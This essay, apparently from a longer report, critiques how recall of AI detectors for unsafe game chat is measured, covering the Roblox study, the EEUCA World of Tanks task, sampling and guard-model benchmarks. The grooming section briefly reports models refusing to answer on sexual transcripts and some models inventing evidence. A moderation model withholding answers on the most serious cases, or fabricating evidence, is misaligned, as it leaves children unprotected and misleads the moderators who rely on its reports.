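With examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B caught 248 of the 287 unsafe conversations (Wilson interval 82% to 90%). Llama 4 without examples caught 234 (77% to 86%). Both models read the same conversations, which separate intervals don't account for, so the overlap doesn't show that the difference is just noise.

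McNemar's test uses the pairing. It counts the unsafe conversations that only the first model caught (*b*) and those that only the second caught (*c*). Conversations that both caught or both missed drop out, because they carry no information about which model is better. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which reports the test together with Wilson intervals, gives this formula:

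χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning two equally good models would produce a result this large less than 5% of the time. When *b* + *c* is below 25, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version of the test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss.

For Mistral 7B and Llama 4, *b* − *c* is 14, but the study doesn't report how many unsafe conversations both models caught. If Mistral 7B caught everything Llama 4 did and 14 more, the difference is clearly real, because all 14 disagreements favor Mistral 7B. At most, the two could disagree on 92 conversations, with 53 caught only by Mistral 7B and 39 only by Llama 4. The statistic would then be 1.8, which is not significant.

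The difference between gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4, both given examples, is more certain. They caught 205 and 121 unsafe cases, so *b* − *c* is 84, and the totals allow at most 248 disagreements. Even with that many, χ² would be 83²/248, or about 28. The higher recall of gpt-oss-120b is therefore very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, however many cases both models caught.

Kaushik and Hasan could settle such questions without releasing any chat. They could publish a file that lists the human label and the eight model labels for each conversation, one conversation per row, which would be enough for every paired test.

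Pairing also reduces the number of items that need labelling. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the usual formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was higher when the two models tended to be right and wrong on the same items.

To compare recall, the test has to be run on only the unsafe conversations. Running it on the whole test set compares accuracy instead, and the safe conversations would largely determine the result.

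### The EEUCA 2026 task and its three extremism messages

A competition on chat from the online game World of Tanks shows how much can depend on a few messages. EEUCA, a workshop on extracting information about events from text, ran it as a shared task, in which teams build systems from the same data and are ranked on the same test. EEUCA's *The 9th Workshop on Event Extraction and Understanding* defined six classes and used macro-F1 as the official score. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the six classes' F1 scores, so the rarest class counts as much as the most common.

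The data came from *GameTox* (Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 53,000 messages. ChatGPT proposed a label for each message, and five annotators split the messages between them and checked the proposed labels. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.78 in a pilot round of 500 messages and 0.91 in a later round of 500, after revised instructions and group discussion. Most messages had only one human check, and an annotator who sees a proposed label may be inclined to accept it.

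Naseem and colleagues report removing duplicate messages, but competitors still found many. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) reports that 40.2% of the training messages are exact duplicates and that 13.4% share their text with a message that has a different label. In *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026) ignored small differences such as capital letters and counted 340 distinct texts with conflicting labels, which cover 7,416 messages, or 17.3% of the training set.

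That percentage overstates the problem. The abbreviation for "good game" accounts for 2,703 of the 7,416 messages, and 99.9% of its labels are "non-toxic". Other texts do have conflicting labels. One common exclamation appears 208 times, with 77% of its labels "other offensive" and 22% "non-toxic". Guragain and colleagues argue that such a message can mean different things in different matches. They may be right, but the systems in the competition received each message without any context from the match, so they could not tell the cases apart.

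Shi, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *syuhhh@EEUCA 2026*, came first among 35 teams with a macro-F1 of 0.7041, using a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The second-placed system scored 0.6725. Guragain and colleagues came third with 0.6441 and had the highest accuracy, 90.6%. Pulipaka was fourth with 0.6234. Labelling every message non-toxic would have given an accuracy of 81% but a macro-F1 of only 0.15.

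Pulipaka also published the results for each class. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from those results.

| Class | Training messages | Test messages | Caught | Recall | 95% interval | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 34,797 | 4,351 | 4,021 | 92% | 92–93% | 0.94 |
| Insults and flaming | 5,925 | 742 | 543 | 73% | 70–76% | 0.74 |
| Other offensive | 1,874 | 235 | 144 | 61% | 55–67% | 0.44 |
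| Hate and harassment | 279 | 36 | 16 | 44% | 30–60% | 0.43 |
| Threats | 60 | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% | 0.33 |
| Extremism | 24 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 44–100% | 0.86 |

Only 11 of the 5,375 messages in the test set are threats or extremism, but those two classes account for a third of the official score.

Pulipaka's system caught all three extremism messages and raised one false alarm, for an F1 of 6/7, or 0.857. If it had missed one of the three, that F1 would have been 4/6, or 0.667. Because macro-F1 averages six classes, this loss of 0.19 would have lowered it by about 0.03, to 0.592. That drop is larger than the 0.021 gap between third and fourth place. Without the false alarm, the system would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.647 and come third.

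A paired test on the extremism messages could not show a significant difference between any two teams either. If one system caught all three messages and another caught none, the exact McNemar test would give a *p*-value of 0.25, the probability that three coin tosses all land the same way. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

The same caution applies to claims about why a system did well. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, came seventh with a score of 0.5883. They credit 0.026 of it to extra training data from outside gaming and 0.037 to their model's design, and conclude that the design mattered more. These two gains differ by 0.011, and a single extremism message can change the score by about three times that. They acknowledge that scores for the rare classes would have shown more clearly where the gains came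 from.

### Validation scores that did not carry over

Teams also had a validation set of 5,367 labelled messages for choosing between versions of a system before the final test, but it was a poor guide in Pulipaka's experiments.

| System | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model pre-trained on chat from another game | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2B in two stages (toxic or not, then which kind) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
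| Gemma 12B | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 5% synthetic data | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Pulipaka calls this a "validation trap" and suspects that annotators labelled the two sets differently, so models that rarely predicted the minority classes did well on one set and badly on the other. Chance could explain part of the difference at least as plausibly. If the validation set had a similar share of extremism, it also held only a few extremist messages, and a system that caught those could easily miss the three in the test set. Missing all three would have lowered the score of Pulipaka's best system by 0.14.

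The results for synthetic data also seem uncertain. Pulipaka added machine-written paraphrases of the rarer kinds of toxic messages to the training data and concluded that a share of 5% worked best. The test score was 0.62 at 5%, 0.46 at 7% and 0.59 at 10%. It is hard to see why raising the share to 7% would lower the score so much and raising it to 10% would mostly restore it. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of this pattern is due to chance.

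Larger gaps are more trustworthy. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B beat zero-shot GPT-4o-mini by 0.21 on the test, and extremism cases could account for at most 0.14 of that gap, even if GPT-4o-mini detected none of them. But fine-tuning also fitted Llama to this dataset's labelling conventions, which GPT-4o-mini had to infer from a prompt, and both models date from 2024. The result is weak evidence about how today's models would compare.

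### Finding enough unsafe conversations

The simplest way to get a fair sample of unsafe conversations is to draw conversations at random and label all of them, as Kaushik and Hasan did. This was affordable because 14.6% of their conversations were unsafe. At lower prevalence the reading quickly becomes impractical:

| Unsafe conversations in the sample | 95% interval if measured recall is 70% | Conversations to read at 14.6% prevalence | Conversations to read at 0.1% prevalence |
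|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40–89% | 70 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 52–83% | 210 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 60–78% | 680 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 6,800 | 1,000,000 |

If 0.1% of conversations are unsafe, annotators would have to read about 287,000 to find 287 unsafe ones, the number in the Roblox test. At one minute each, that would take almost 4,800 hours.

Stratified sampling is cheaper. A classifier first sorts the conversations into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look. Annotators then read a random sample from each stratum, with a larger share from the suspicious ones, and the researchers weight each conversation by the number it stands for. In an invented collection of 100,000 conversations, annotators read 1,000 from each of three strata:

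| Stratum | Conversations | Weight | Unsafe found | Unsafe after weighting | Caught by the tested model | Caught after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High suspicion | 2,000 | 2 | 300 | 600 | 270 | 540 |
| Medium | 18,000 | 18 | 20 | 360 | 10 | 180 |
| Low | 80,000 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 321 | 1,040 | 280 | 720 |

The annotators find 321 unsafe conversations in the sample of 3,000, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained about 31. Without the weights, the model's recall would be 280/321, or 87%. This is too high because the sample contains a disproportionate number of obvious cases. The correct estimate, which uses the weights, is 720/1,040, or 69%.

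*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes this method for platforms' reports under EU law, notes that people still make the final decision on every sampled item. A poor sorting classifier therefore makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it. The paper also advises spending most of the labelling effort on strata where violations are neither very rare nor very common, since their violation rates are the hardest to estimate from a few items.

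*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares stratified sampling with plain random sampling for estimating the recall of a classifier, though on notes of interviews with firms rather than chat. The researchers drew 60 items from each of ten strata and repeated this 1,000 times. Both methods gave an average recall of about 0.95, but stratified sampling reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

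*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using fixed strata. That chance rises with a risk score from the platform's safety models. Each sampled item is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If a few items have extreme scores, this can make the estimate less reliable, because a small number of heavily weighted items then determine the result.

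Recall in the invented example is also uncertain, because one unsafe conversation from the low-suspicion stratum counts as 80. If the annotators had found two there, both missed by the model, recall would drop to 64%, and if they had found none, it would rise to 75%. The ordinary Wilson interval doesn't apply to weighted counts, so researchers need another method, such as randomly resampling each stratum many times and recalculating recall each time.

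### Looking at what the model passed

Platforms can easily get labels from the conversations that moderators review after a model flags them. These labels are enough to measure precision, but they give no information about recall because they leave out the unsafe conversations that the model missed. Suppose moderators review 100 flagged conversations and confirm that 73 are unsafe. The model's recall is 88% if it missed 10 unsafe conversations and 7% if it missed 1,000, but the moderators see the same 100 conversations in either case.

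In their second stage, Kaushik and Hasan reviewed conversations that gpt-oss-120b had labelled "Absolutely UNSAFE" but none of the 24,834 it had labelled "Absolutely SAFE", so they could not count the unsafe conversations it had missed. In their random test sample, 82 of the 1,357 conversations the model passed as safe (6.0%) were unsafe. As a rough estimate, the same rate would mean about 1,500 missed unsafe conversations among the 24,834. Using the Wilson interval for the 6.0% gives a range of about 1,200 to 1,850.

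The estimate assumes that the rest of the corpus resembles the sample. This is supported by the model passing 67.9% of the conversations in the test and 67.4% in the rest of the corpus. The true number could still be higher, because annotators may have overlooked unsafe chat among the 1,357 and because the prompt's examples came from the same sample.

The same method casts doubt on one of the study's better results, that reviewers confirmed 73% of the "Absolutely UNSAFE" conversations they read. If precision was the same as in the test, about 3,840 of the 12,023 conversations outside "Absolutely SAFE" were unsafe. At 73%, the "Absolutely UNSAFE" group alone would contain about 3,810 unsafe conversations. That would leave almost none among the 6,815 conversations with the two middle labels, although these labels exist for borderline cases. The 73% is probably too high by the standard of the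 test labels, because the reviewers knew the model's verdict.

A random sample of a few hundred "Absolutely SAFE" conversations would have provided a direct check. On a platform where unsafe chat is much rarer, a sample this small gives little information about how much of it the model misses. If annotators read 1,000 passed conversations and find nothing unsafe, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the unsafe share is still 0.38%. For a model that passes nearly all of the roughly 122 million blocks of chat that Roblox's users produce each day, that is up to 470,000 missed conversations a day. Stratifying the passed conversations by the model's score, and reading more of those just below the threshold, would narrow the range.

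### When the test set shapes the system

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test items to build or choose the system. Leakage, which is when information from the test gets into the system, usually makes scores too high, and it can't be detected from a confidence interval.

In the Roblox study, the few-shot examples were extracts from the conversations used for scoring. The direct effect on recall is probably small. If ten of the 205 caught conversations had supplied examples, leaving them out would lower recall only from 71.4% to 70.4%. The indirect effect is harder to estimate. The researchers chose the examples to correct mistakes on this sample, so the prompts may suit these 2,000 conversations better than others. They also picked the best of eight runs on the same sample, and the best score of several is usually partly due to luck. The chosen run led the next-best model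 by 5.6 points in F1, a large enough gap that the choice itself may well have been right.

A held-out split would fix this. The researchers could have used 400 of the 2,000 conversations, including about 57 unsafe ones, to choose the examples, the wording, the label rule and the model, then scored the final system once on the other 1,600. With about 230 unsafe conversations in that set, a recall of 71% would have an interval of 65% to 77%, only slightly wider than the present one. The split should keep each recording session together, since neighbouring blocks can contain the same users and even the same exchange.

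The World of Tanks competition had a separate test set, but information from it may still have influenced the systems. Pulipaka reports test scores for 16 variants, and the submitted one had a lower validation score than the same model without synthetic data, so the test score seems to have guided the choice. Karki and colleagues trained on 100 synthetic extremism messages without checking whether any matched a message in the test set. Because the test set had only three extremism messages, a single match could have noticeably affected recall.

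Repeated messages also make scores harder to interpret. One component of the system built by Guragain and colleagues looks up a test message among the training and validation messages and, if it finds enough copies, adopts their most common label. The competition's rules allow this, and real players do repeat themselves. But the lookup can raise a score without improving detection of new messages, and a grooming detector has to recognise approaches it has not seen before. Reporting a separate score for test messages whose text never appears in the training data would show how well a system does without relying on those copies.

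Later language models are unlikely to have trained on the labelled Roblox conversations, because Kaushik and Hasan never released them. GameTox has been public since 2025, so a newer model that does well on it may have trained on some of its labels.

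## How much do prompt, context and model choice change recall?

Sampling error in the Roblox test is about ±5 points of recall, but changing the prompt can change recall far more. When Kaushik and Hasan added examples to their prompt, recall rose from 46% to 86% for Mistral 7B, fell from 82% to 60% for Llama 4, and barely changed for gpt-oss-120b.

### Better detection or a lower threshold?

Recall rises when a model gets better at telling unsafe chat from safe chat, but also when it flags more of everything. Mistral 7B's false-positive rate rose from 30% to 63% with the examples, so much of its extra recall must have come from flagging more. The share of all conversations it flagged rose from 33% to 67%, while Llama 4's share fell from 68% to 38%.

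Precision on its own would be misleading here. Mistral 7B's fell from 20.3% to 18.6%, which looks like a loss of skill, but precision usually falls when a model flags more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, has a measure that separates skill from readiness to flag:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The measure d′ assumes the model gives every conversation a hidden suspicion score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe conversations form two bell curves of equal width. It is the distance between the peaks of these curves, so moving only the threshold doesn't change it.

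Without examples, Mistral 7B had a d′ of 0.42, which corresponds to a recall of 78% at a false-positive rate of 63%. The actual recall was 86%, so about 31 of the 40 extra points came from the change in threshold and 9 from better separation. The table shows the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | Recall, zero-shot → few-shot | False-positive rate | d′ | Few-shot recall if only the threshold had moved |
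|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% → 86% | 30% → 63% | 0.42 → 0.76 | 78% |
| Llama 4 | 82% → 60% | 66% → 34% | 0.50 → 0.65 | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% → 71% | 31% → 26% | 1.12 → 1.22 | 68% |
| Phi-4 | 40% → 42% | 14% → 13% | 0.82 → 0.94 | 38% |

All four models separated the classes a little better when the prompt included examples. For three of them, recall rose by four to six points, which could be chance. The examples also came from the test conversations. The differences between models were larger, and no prompt brought Mistral 7B or Llama 4 close to gpt-oss-120b.

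It is hard to predict which way examples will push a model. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 100 messages from the game Dota 2, 32 of them toxic, with and without five fixed examples. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Model and prompt | Toxic messages caught (of 32) | Clean messages flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
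| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5, five fixed examples | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, five retrieved examples | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 29 | 6 |
| GPT-4, five fixed examples | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-4, five retrieved examples | 30 | 10 |

The fixed examples mostly lowered GPT-3.5's threshold for flagging a message, since d′ stayed near 1.7. With the same examples, GPT-4 missed only four more unsafe messages and raised only four more false alarms. In the "retrieved" rows, software chose as examples the five labelled messages most similar to the one being judged. This raised recall for both models, but also increased false alarms.

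### The label rule is also a threshold

Of the three cuts that their four labels allow, Kaushik and Hasan tested only the most sensitive, which counts everything except "Absolutely SAFE" as unsafe. Their label counts for the rest of the corpus show how much chat gpt-oss-120b would have flagged under each:

| Labels counted as unsafe | Share of conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| "Absolutely UNSAFE" only | 14% |
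| Both "UNSAFE" labels | 17% or 30% |
| All except "Absolutely SAFE" | 33% |

The middle row has two values because of the misprint in the published label counts.

If the model used its labels in the same proportions on the 1,999 test conversations, the strictest cutoff would have flagged about 282 of them. If those flags were right only as often as the model's flags in general (32%), they would catch about 90 unsafe conversations, a recall of 31%. If half were right, recall would be 49% and the false-positive rate 8%. Recall could not exceed 71%, the recall at the loosest cutoff.

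The same label rule can also set different thresholds for different models. A model that often answers "Possibly SAFE" will flag many conversations under the tested rule, even if it uses "Absolutely UNSAFE" only for conversations that are actually unsafe. This may have made Mistral 7B and Llama 4 look worse than they were.

Token probabilities would allow many more than three cuts. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. All four labels start with "Absolutely" or "Possibly", so the probability of a label is the product of two steps (assuming, for simplicity, that each word is one token). Take an invented conversation:

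| First word | Second word | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely (60%) | UNSAFE (10%) | 6% |
| Absolutely (60%) | SAFE (90%) | 54% |
| Possibly (40%) | UNSAFE (30%) | 12% |
| Possibly (40%) | SAFE (70%) | 28% |

The model would answer "Absolutely SAFE", but the two unsafe labels together have a probability of 18%. An operator who wanted high recall could flag every conversation where this combined probability is above 15%. Sorting the test conversations by this probability and moving the threshold down the list would give the full curve.

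Using the label's probability as a score works less well for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which writes out its reasoning first. By the time it reaches the label, one answer usually has a probability near 100%. Researchers could instead run each conversation 20 times and use the share of unsafe answers as the score. They could also ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, but models tend to give the same few round numbers, which leaves fewer usable thresholds.

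### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen also compared the GPT models with much smaller ones. The best of these was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on 2,613 Dota 2 messages in 49 minutes on an ordinary processor. They also fine-tuned DialoGPT, a small model built for conversation, on Dota 2 chat. The support vector machine in the table was trained on Wikipedia comments instead.

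| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 92% | 4% | 0.10 s | $5 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 91% | 9% | 1.1 s | about $1,400 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 84% | 24% | 0.71 s | $1,400 |
| Support vector machine | 61% | 3% | 0.04 s | $0.50 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 51% | 20% | 0.16 s | $5 |

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen conclude that DistilBERT is the best choice overall, and on cost and speed they are clearly right. At Roblox's 6.1 billion messages a day, DistilBERT would cost about $30,000 a day at $5 per million messages, and GPT about $8.5 million at $1,400 per million. The GPT costs are rough, since the few-shot prompt is listed as slightly cheaper than the zero-shot one even though it contains more text, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

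The case is weaker on accuracy. GPT-4 caught 29 of 32 toxic messages, which gives its recall a Wilson interval of 76% to 97%. The small models were tested on a different set of 654 messages, and their published scores imply that about 45% of those were toxic, against 32% in the GPT test. The higher share inflates their precision, so the table gives false-positive rates instead. DistilBERT had also learned this dataset's labelling habits from thousands of examples, while GPT-4 was given none. Pulipaka's results on World of Tanks chat, where a fine-tuned model beat a prompted one, have the same weakness.

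The support vector machine's recall of 61% understates its ability to detect toxic messages. Its ROC-AUC was 0.90, so it usually ranked toxic messages above clean ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them. DialoGPT performed poorly even after fine-tuning, which shows that fine-tuning does not guarantee a good detector.

Ubisoft, the publisher of Rainbow Six Siege, uses a small model on live chat. *Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) describes how the company replaced separate BERT models for two games with a single one, adding a special token at the start of each input to identify the game. The single model's macro-averaged F1 was 43.2%, against 40.8% for the separate models. These scores are much lower than DistilBERT's, but they average over many categories of toxic text, including rare ones. Weighting the categories by size gives 82% for one game and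 87% for the other, mostly because non-toxic text is so common. Neither average measures how much toxic chat the model catches.

Ubisoft's researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini on lines that three annotators had labelled unanimously, which should be the easy cases. Its weighted F1 for separating toxic from non-toxic lines was 86.7%. On the lines it called toxic, it scored 38% for choosing the right category. That score rose to 79% when the researchers left out lines that the annotators had labelled non-toxic, so false alarms were a large part of the problem. With an updated set of categories, two versions of the prompt differed by three points of F1, while changing the randomness setting made almost no difference.

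Yang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini to help label training data in other languages and used the small model for live chat. They report that the small model finds an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a sanction. Recall can't be calculated from this figure without a count of the players the model missed.

None of these comparisons included a guard model. The closest evidence comes from an earlier Ubisoft study, *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023), which tested three ready-made toxicity filters. The filters caught 24% to 30% of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege and 38% to 50% in For Honor. It is still unknown how many unsafe game conversations the newer guard models would catch.

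### Three commercial models on YouTube comments

The Roblox test did not include the leading commercial models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cyberbullying Detection in Real-World YouTube Comments* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three of them on 5,080 comments, of which 1,334 were harmful. All three received the same short prompt, which did not define harm in detail.

| Model | Harmful comments caught | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
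|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 143 | 84% | 3.8% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 354 | 87% | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 83 | 72% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

Muminovic describes the models as having distinct moderation philosophies, with Gemini proactive and Claude conservative. Much of the difference may simply be in their thresholds for flagging. Claude's recall was 15 points below Gemini's, but its d′ was slightly higher. The bell-curve model predicts that Claude's recall would have been about 90% if it had flagged as readily as Gemini.

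The models also made different mistakes. Only 12 harmless comments were flagged by all three, so a rule requiring all three to agree would have had a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Its recall would have been between 44% and 72%, depending on how much the models' misses overlapped. For a platform with few moderators, that could be a better trade-off than any single model offers, though it would cost three times as much to run.

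These d′ values are more than twice the best one in the Roblox test, but the gap can't be attributed to the models alone because the tests also differed. Muminovic chose four videos where abuse was common and had the models judge one comment at a time. The models in the Roblox test had to find the unsafe lines in blocks of 50, after the platform's filter had already removed many of the obvious ones.

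The four open-weight models in the Roblox study date from 2023 to 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. There seems to be no published test of the newer models on youth game chat, so the 71% recall should not be taken as the limit of what language models can do. Kaushik and Hasan could run a newer open-weight model on their 2,000 conversations without sending any chat off their own computers. The best Roblox run reached a d′ of 1.2, far below the value of about 3.2 needed to catch 80% of unsafe conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

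### How much of the conversation the model sees

A detector that judges single messages is hard to compare with one that judges blocks of messages. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of safe messages and its errors are independent. If a block of 50 messages counts as flagged whenever any message in it is, the filter will flag 39% of entirely safe blocks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To flag only 5%, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message.

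Giving a model more of a conversation can raise recall considerably. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a test on 128 scam conversations and 150 harmless ones. A model given only the last 4 messages caught 55.5% of the scams, and one given the last 16 caught 82.0%. With the whole transcript, the same underlying model caught about 97% and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless conversations. Scammers, like groomers, build trust gradually, but these conversations were short enough to fit into a single prompt, and a grooming chat of 2,000 messages spread over weeks is a harder case.

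The benefit has been smaller in game chat. Ubisoft's 2023 system, ToxBuster, read each line together with the earlier chat and information about who had written it and for which team. Yang and colleagues report that this raised average recall from 77.9% to 83.6% on Rainbow Six Siege, from 82.2% to 85.6% on For Honor, and from 84.8% to 85.1% on Dota 2. They suggest that there was less room for improvement on Dota 2, partly because that data contained only messages visible to all players. Their averages weight each class by its size, which makes average recall equal to accuracy, so the gains could have come from fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both.

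Context does not always help. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which adding previous comments or article titles improved F1 by two to six points, and others in which generic context made no difference or made results worse. The type of context probably matters. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), adding a two-sentence description of the video under discussion raised recall by an average of 12 points. However, GPT-4.1 without the description had the lowest false-positive rate, 3.9%.

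*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 4 on Instagram messages that 26 adolescents had donated, giving it the 50 messages before each one it judged. False alarms were the main difficulty. In early trials, the model was too sensitive to slang, joking and emotional exchanges. Only 41 of the 7,528 labelled messages were harassment, so a false-positive rate of 5% would have produced about 370 false alarms.

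Lu and colleagues responded by adding a second model stage. A second stage that only rechecks what the first one flagged can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed harassment. If each stage flagged 90% of the harassment it received, the two together would catch 81%. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators saw 10 earlier messages while the model was given 50, and the annotators' kappa was just 0.11. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of a longer exchange.

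Fixed blocks can split an exchange into halves that may each look harmless. Kaushik and Hasan cut the chat every 50 lines regardless of content, so an exchange that spans *n* lines from its first message to its last has a chance of (*n* − 1)/50 of being split. That is 18% for an exchange spanning 10 lines and 58% for one spanning 30. An exchange can easily span 30 lines when other players' messages appear in between. The annotators read the same blocks, so they could have missed these cases too, and the published recall would not count them as misses.

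Overlapping blocks would reduce the problem. If a new block started every 25 lines, any exchange of up to 26 lines would appear whole in at least one block. This would double the computation and give the model two chances to flag each harmless line.

### Seeing grooming in ordinary conversations

Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, tested whether models find grooming where there is none. They used eight real conversations that were not grooming, four innocuous and four with sexual content. They asked six models eight questions about each conversation, ten times per question, which produced 3,840 answers. Half of the questions asked for a risk assessment and half for advice.

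The risk questions came in two versions. One asked whether a participant was "at risk", and the other whether they were "at risk of online grooming". Prosser and Edwards scored each answer from +2 (no grooming risk found, with good evidence) to −2 (definite grooming found, with harmful reasoning). These are the averages for the six conversations that every model assessed:

| Model | "At risk" | "At risk of online grooming" |
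|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.82 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.02 | 0.03 |

All six models did worse when three words added to the question named grooming. Some invented evidence, and some gave opposite verdicts on the same conversation in different runs. The test used eight hand-picked conversations, so it cannot give a false-positive rate, and the models are now old. There seems to be no newer test of the same design.

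The Roblox prompt names grooming twice, so it may have had a similar effect. People reviewed 80 conversations that gpt-oss-120b had flagged for grooming and found that 26 were safe. Running the prompt again without the word, but with the same behaviours described, would show whether the word itself causes false alarms. Removing the word might also lower recall, so the researchers would need to report both false alarms and recall.

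The companion study, *Helpful or Harmful?* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024), used eight excerpts in which offenders talked with adult decoys posing as children. Models generally judged the excerpts better from a short written description than from the transcript. Mistral 7B's average score, on a similar scale, was 0.2 with transcripts and 1.4 with descriptions. But a person wrote the descriptions, and so had already done the hardest part, interpreting the transcript.

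When asked about grooming risk, both ChatGPT versions gave no answer on four of the eight transcripts, and these were the four with openly sexual content. A moderation system that treats a missing answer as "safe" will miss some of the most serious conversations. If researchers drop refusals from the test, the published recall will not count those misses.

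## Does one recall figure hide failures on particular harms?

Overall recall counts every missed conversation equally, whether it contains a swear word or an adult's attempt to meet a child. Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe conversations, most of them unsafe only because of profanity:

| Harm | Conversations | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Grooming | 50 | 15 | 30% |
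| All unsafe | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |

Overall recall is 87%, even though the model misses 35 of the 50 grooming conversations. If it missed all 50, overall recall would still be 85.5%. Raising recall on profanity from 90% to 95% would add almost five percentage points to overall recall, while doubling recall on grooming would add only 1.5.

A useful report therefore gives recall and the number of cases for each harm. Here, the model caught 15 of 50 cases, a recall of 30% with a 95% Wilson interval of 19% to 44%, so another model that caught 20 would not be clearly better.

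Kaushik and Hasan did not publish recall for each harm in the Roblox test. Of the 5,208 conversations that gpt-oss-120b labelled "Absolutely UNSAFE" in the rest of the corpus, 1,255 (24%) were categorized as grooming. If grooming made up the same share of the 287 unsafe test conversations, the test had about 69 grooming cases. The model missed 82 conversations in total, so it could have reached its 71% recall while catching every grooming case or none of them. By the same estimate, the test had only about five requests for PII, too few to measure recall on that harm.

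### Guard models differ by harm

*Shieldstral* compares ten guard models on 52 narrow categories of harm. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, of five of the models on three categories that matter in children's chat. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details.

| Guard model | Bullying | Child grooming | Doxxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | 95.7 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 92.2 | 52.8 | 80.9 |
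| OmniGuard | 91.0 | 73.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 74.7 | 88.4 | 93.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 28.4 | 6.2 | 21.7 |

A platform that tested only for bullying would see little difference between ShieldGemma and OmniGuard, and would rank both above GPT-OSS-Safeguard, even though GPT-OSS-Safeguard is much better at detecting grooming.

F1 is not recall, but it limits what recall can be. If a category has equal numbers of matching and non-matching texts, as the test's design intended, then:

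recall = F1 × (1 + false-positive rate) / (2 − F1)

ShieldGemma's recall on grooming must therefore be between 36% and 72%, compared with at least 86% on bullying. The test has two weaknesses for this purpose. Language models wrote the texts, and the non-matching texts contain a closely related harm. A model therefore loses points for confusing two kinds of child sexual abuse, even though any platform would block both.

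*SalamahBench* (2026), which covers Arabic-language models, reports recall by harm. On sex-related crimes, Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 73.3% but caught only 12.1% of the unsafe responses. Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% in every category. For four categories, including child sexual exploitation, the lower ends of the intervals around its recall ranged from 67% to 73%, because splitting the data by harm leaves fewer cases in each category.

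### What the Roblox review measured

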